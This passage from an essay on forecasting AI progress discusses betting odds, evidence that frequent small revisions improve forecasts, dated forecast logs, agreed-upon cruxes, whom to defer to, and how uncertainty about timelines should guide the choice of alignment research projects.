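Odds can also make it hard to infer people's beliefs from whether they bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Leaving interest aside, that is a good deal for Colburn only if he thinks the end is at least 50% likely. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should refuse, so the shortage of takers doesn't show that worried people are insincere. Caplan still scoffs at the idea that AI will kill everyone, although he grants that it has developed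 much faster than most people expected. This is consistent with his 2023 revision, because an AI passing economics exams is weak evidence about extinction.

### Small updates and a dated log

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of how forecasters revise their beliefs. It followed 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The table groups them by how often and how much they revised. A Brier score measures a forecast's squared error, so lower is better. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

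| Revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success is not a reason for others to shrink their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, though the gains from larger revisions were tiny.

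Revising often is a more useful habit to copy. Forecasters who revised often started out no more accurate than the others but finished much more accurate. They also logged in more and clicked more news links. Those who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse, so returning to a question wasn't enough by itself. The average forecaster revised only once per question.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that these results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. AI in 2026 looked more like drug trials in this respect, so the results may not carry over to it. A forecaster who had trained herself to change her forecasts two points at a time would have reacted far too slowly to the Navier–Stokes proof. The study supports checking a forecast often and moving it as far as the evidence requires.

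A dated log makes this easier to do honestly. Each entry records the old number, the new number and the reason for the change, classed as news, further thought, a change of method or someone else's opinion. No study shows that keeping a log improves accuracy, but it does preserve the reasons for each revision. Eli Lifland can no longer say exactly why he made his largest one. Making the forecast again from scratch a week later, before any news arrives, also helps show how much of the movement is noise.

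*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows what a good log looks like in safety research. On 6 March, the researchers registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 would behave in real use. After the model's release, but before anyone on the study had looked at the outcomes, they registered a second set from a more realistic simulation. They later found a programming error and a baseline rate miscopied as 74 incidents per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. They reported the original, revised and corrected results side by side, so readers can see how much each change helped.

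People without a log can try a test that Scott Aaronson proposed in September 2026, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson imagined sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and asked whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He answered "yes, absolutely" and added, "No backsies." The test is good at exposing standards that someone has quietly dropped. But it relies on memory, and some old standards deserved to be dropped, as Hofstadter's view of chess did.

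### Cruxes named in advance

Two researchers who disagree can choose a crux before the evidence arrives and write down how much each possible answer would change their views. Sarma and colleagues do this for the main disputes about AGI and say what would resolve each. For example, to judge whether current methods are enough, they would check whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems. Rising benchmark scores wouldn't settle the question because both sides already expect them.

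The evidence that cruxes help resolve disagreements is mixed. The best crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found would have closed only about 5% of the disagreement about extinction, while in METR's small pilot a single condition closed most of a disagreement about the pace of research. Alignment researchers should therefore expect cruxes about the next experiment to help more than cruxes about extinction. One promising crux is whether training on advice improves behaviour in agent tasks, since Yudkowsky's supporters and Barnett's can both predict the result.

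It is hard to word a crux so that people agree when it has happened. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if agents complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Within months, agents in Ryan Greenblatt's tests were doing projects at least that large, but their code was poor, so someone with long timelines could fairly ask whether the projects were complete. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires, because AI has passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change much after any of them.

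### Whom to defer to

Most researchers have to rely on others for many of their beliefs about AI, and the two obvious groups to rely on, AI experts and skilled forecasters, have both been badly wrong. In 2022, both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have helped. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighing knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

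In the 2022 tournament, the experts were less wrong about AI and the superforecasters were less wrong about climate technology. Based on this limited evidence, it seems sensible to give more weight to specialists on capabilities and to superforecasters on adoption. Driverless cars will be a small test of this, because LEAP's median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of trips in 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure.

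Researchers can also change how they treat surprising claims without adopting anyone's numbers. The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the attention going to AI risk in a 2015 article, and has since said he was wrong. According to a summary of *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now engages sceptically with wild predictions from people who expect AGI soon, where he used to dismiss them. He still doesn't expect the economy to grow by 30% a year. This modest change fits the record better than full deference would, since forecasters who were right about capabilities in the 2022 tournament did not tend towards any particular view of the risk.

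AI may soon be the best adviser on narrow questions about experiments. The study in which experts did no better than chance also tested a system built on GPT-4.1, which chose the better idea 64.4% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached 77.1% on a different set of ideas with a much smaller model. Both sets consist of ideas that could be scored on benchmarks, and much alignment work can't be scored that way. Before relying on such a system, a laboratory could test whether it helps by having it forecast the results of a few dozen of the laboratory's own experiments.

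### Research under short and long timelines

Uncertainty about timelines matters only when it would change what someone works on. Suppose a ten-year theoretical project is worth 10 units if AGI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while better tests of alignment are worth 6 units if it comes early and 5 if it comes late. If p is the probability that AGI comes early, the expected value is 10(1 − p) for the theory and 5 + p for the tests, so the theory is the better choice only when p is below 5/11, or about 45%.

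A researcher whose probability is 10% should choose the theory, and should still choose it at 20%. A researcher whose probability keeps crossing 45% should choose the tests, because they are useful either way and switching back and forth would waste years. Most of the revisions forecasters made in 2025 and 2026 were small enough that few people should have changed projects because of them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend investing first in work that is valuable on any timeline, which for AI laboratories means safety research and the capacity to evaluate models. They would base protections against dangerous abilities on what models can demonstrably do, and would plan those protections for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building an evaluation too early is a much smaller mistake than building it too late. They also present the opposing arguments that money spent on speculative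 dangers isn't available for present ones, and that almost any precaution looks justified when compared with a possible catastrophe.

A whole field can also prepare for several timelines at once, which one person can't do. If nearly everyone chooses work that is useful on any timeline, the next researcher's best choice may be a neglected project that is useful only if timelines are short.

### Clean questions, hype and the last surprise

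Questions that resolve cleanly may still miss what matters. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the 2027 version of the question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2% for that date. He gave 40% for 2030, while the median expert and superforecaster both gave about 20%, and he suspected that the same rule was lowering the others' forecasts. Some of those low forecasts may therefore have reflected the institute's waiting period, which makes them weaker evidence that experts underestimated AI.

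Bets can also be hard to interpret. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms of a bet between Caplan and Karnofsky, who expects AI to make the world "extremely crazy". Karnofsky wins if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. These terms capture the craziness well, but because he would win after either a boom or a catastrophe, the result would not show whether alignment had succeeded. The best available remedy is to ask several questions about the same belief and write beside each one what its answer would show. Where no question would have a clear-cut answer, a panel of judges can decide, though people may dispute the verdict.

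Public forecasts may also add to hype. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up the progress they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company feared falling behind it. Nobody has measured whether AI timelines have this effect. But a researcher can get most of the benefit of forecasting by privately registering a dated forecast and releasing it once the result is known. Until then, nobody else can criticise the reasoning, and other safety researchers can't plan around the forecast.

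The last worry is that people will learn too much from the latest surprise. They clearly sometimes do, as when Wiblin explained why timelines were getting longer just as agents started to work. A lesson from one surprise is also a hypothesis, and older or unrelated forecasts can test it. Someone who concluded from the 2022 MATH results that forecasts of benchmark scores are always too low could have checked the same contest's forecast for altered images, where progress was slower than expected. Applying that rule in 2025 would have worsened the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high.
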